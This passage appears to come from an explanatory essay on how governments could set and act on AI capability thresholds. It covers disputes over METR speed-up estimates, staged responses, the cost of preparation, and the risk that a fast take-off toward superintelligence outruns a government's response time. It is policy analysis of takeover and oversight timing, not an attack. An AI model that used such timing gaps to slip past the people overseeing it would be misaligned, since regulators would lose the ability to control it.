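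Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that AI is speeding up the work, but they disagree about whether an estimate of 1.9 counts as 2, how long an increase has to last to be sustained, and how much of it AI caused. Rodriguez gives METR's wider range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3, which includes values well below and well above 2. Anthropic also set the threshold, holds the data and would have to pay for the response, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to decide when the company has crossed it.

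Planners have to allow for the time spent arguing over whether a threshold has been crossed. If Anthropic's models crossed one in July but everyone agreed on it only in November, the dispute would have lasted four months, enough for task length to double. A government that needed 12 months to respond after such a dispute would need 16 months of warning, so it would have to lower its trigger from a task length of 10 hours to 5.

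One solution is to respond in stages. A government could begin the cheap steps when the top of the estimated range crossed the threshold, and the expensive ones when the central estimate did. Some of the early alarms would be false. But if the cheap steps cost $5 million, for example, and prevented a loss of $100 million whenever the alarm was real, they would pay for themselves as long as more than one alarm in 20 was real.

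### Shorter responses and their limits

A government can also prepare so that it needs less warning. If it passed the necessary law, signed contracts and trained staff beforehand, it might cut its response time from 12 months to 3. With doublings every four months, the trigger would then move from 10-hour tasks to 48-hour tasks. At that pace, AI would have passed 48 hours in October 2026, so a response begun in November would finish about one month after AI reached 80-hour tasks, rather than ten months after. The government would also need a better test than METR's current one to measure 48-hour tasks.

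This preparation can be expensive. To survive all 25 futures without reducing anyone's pension, the trustees would need a reserve of $350 million. The additional $290 million would cost the fund $5.8 million a year in lost returns, even if nothing went wrong. Sarma and colleagues raise the same concern about AI policy, where badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued as a result.

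Inexpensive, robust plans often leave the hardest decisions unresolved. Few people object to more expertise and better monitoring, because these help in almost any future, but neither settles whether a government should stop a company from training its next model. Allowing the training could be disastrous if a take-off is close, while forbidding it could be a serious mistake if AI is a normal technology. Neither decision can be amended to work well in both cases, so officials eventually have to judge how likely each case is and how much they care about the losses.

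Computer models have a related weakness, because they can vary only what someone thought to include. A planner who fitted a steady trend to Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and did not let that trend change, would have missed the acceleration that followed, even if she had simulated thousands of futures.

Triggers also work only if the take-off lasts longer than the response. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration kept compounding, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and rightly, because any of the bottlenecks could slow the acceleration. But if it were right, a government that started a 12-month response in November 2026 would not finish in time. In a take-off of a few days, it could use only the measures already in place.
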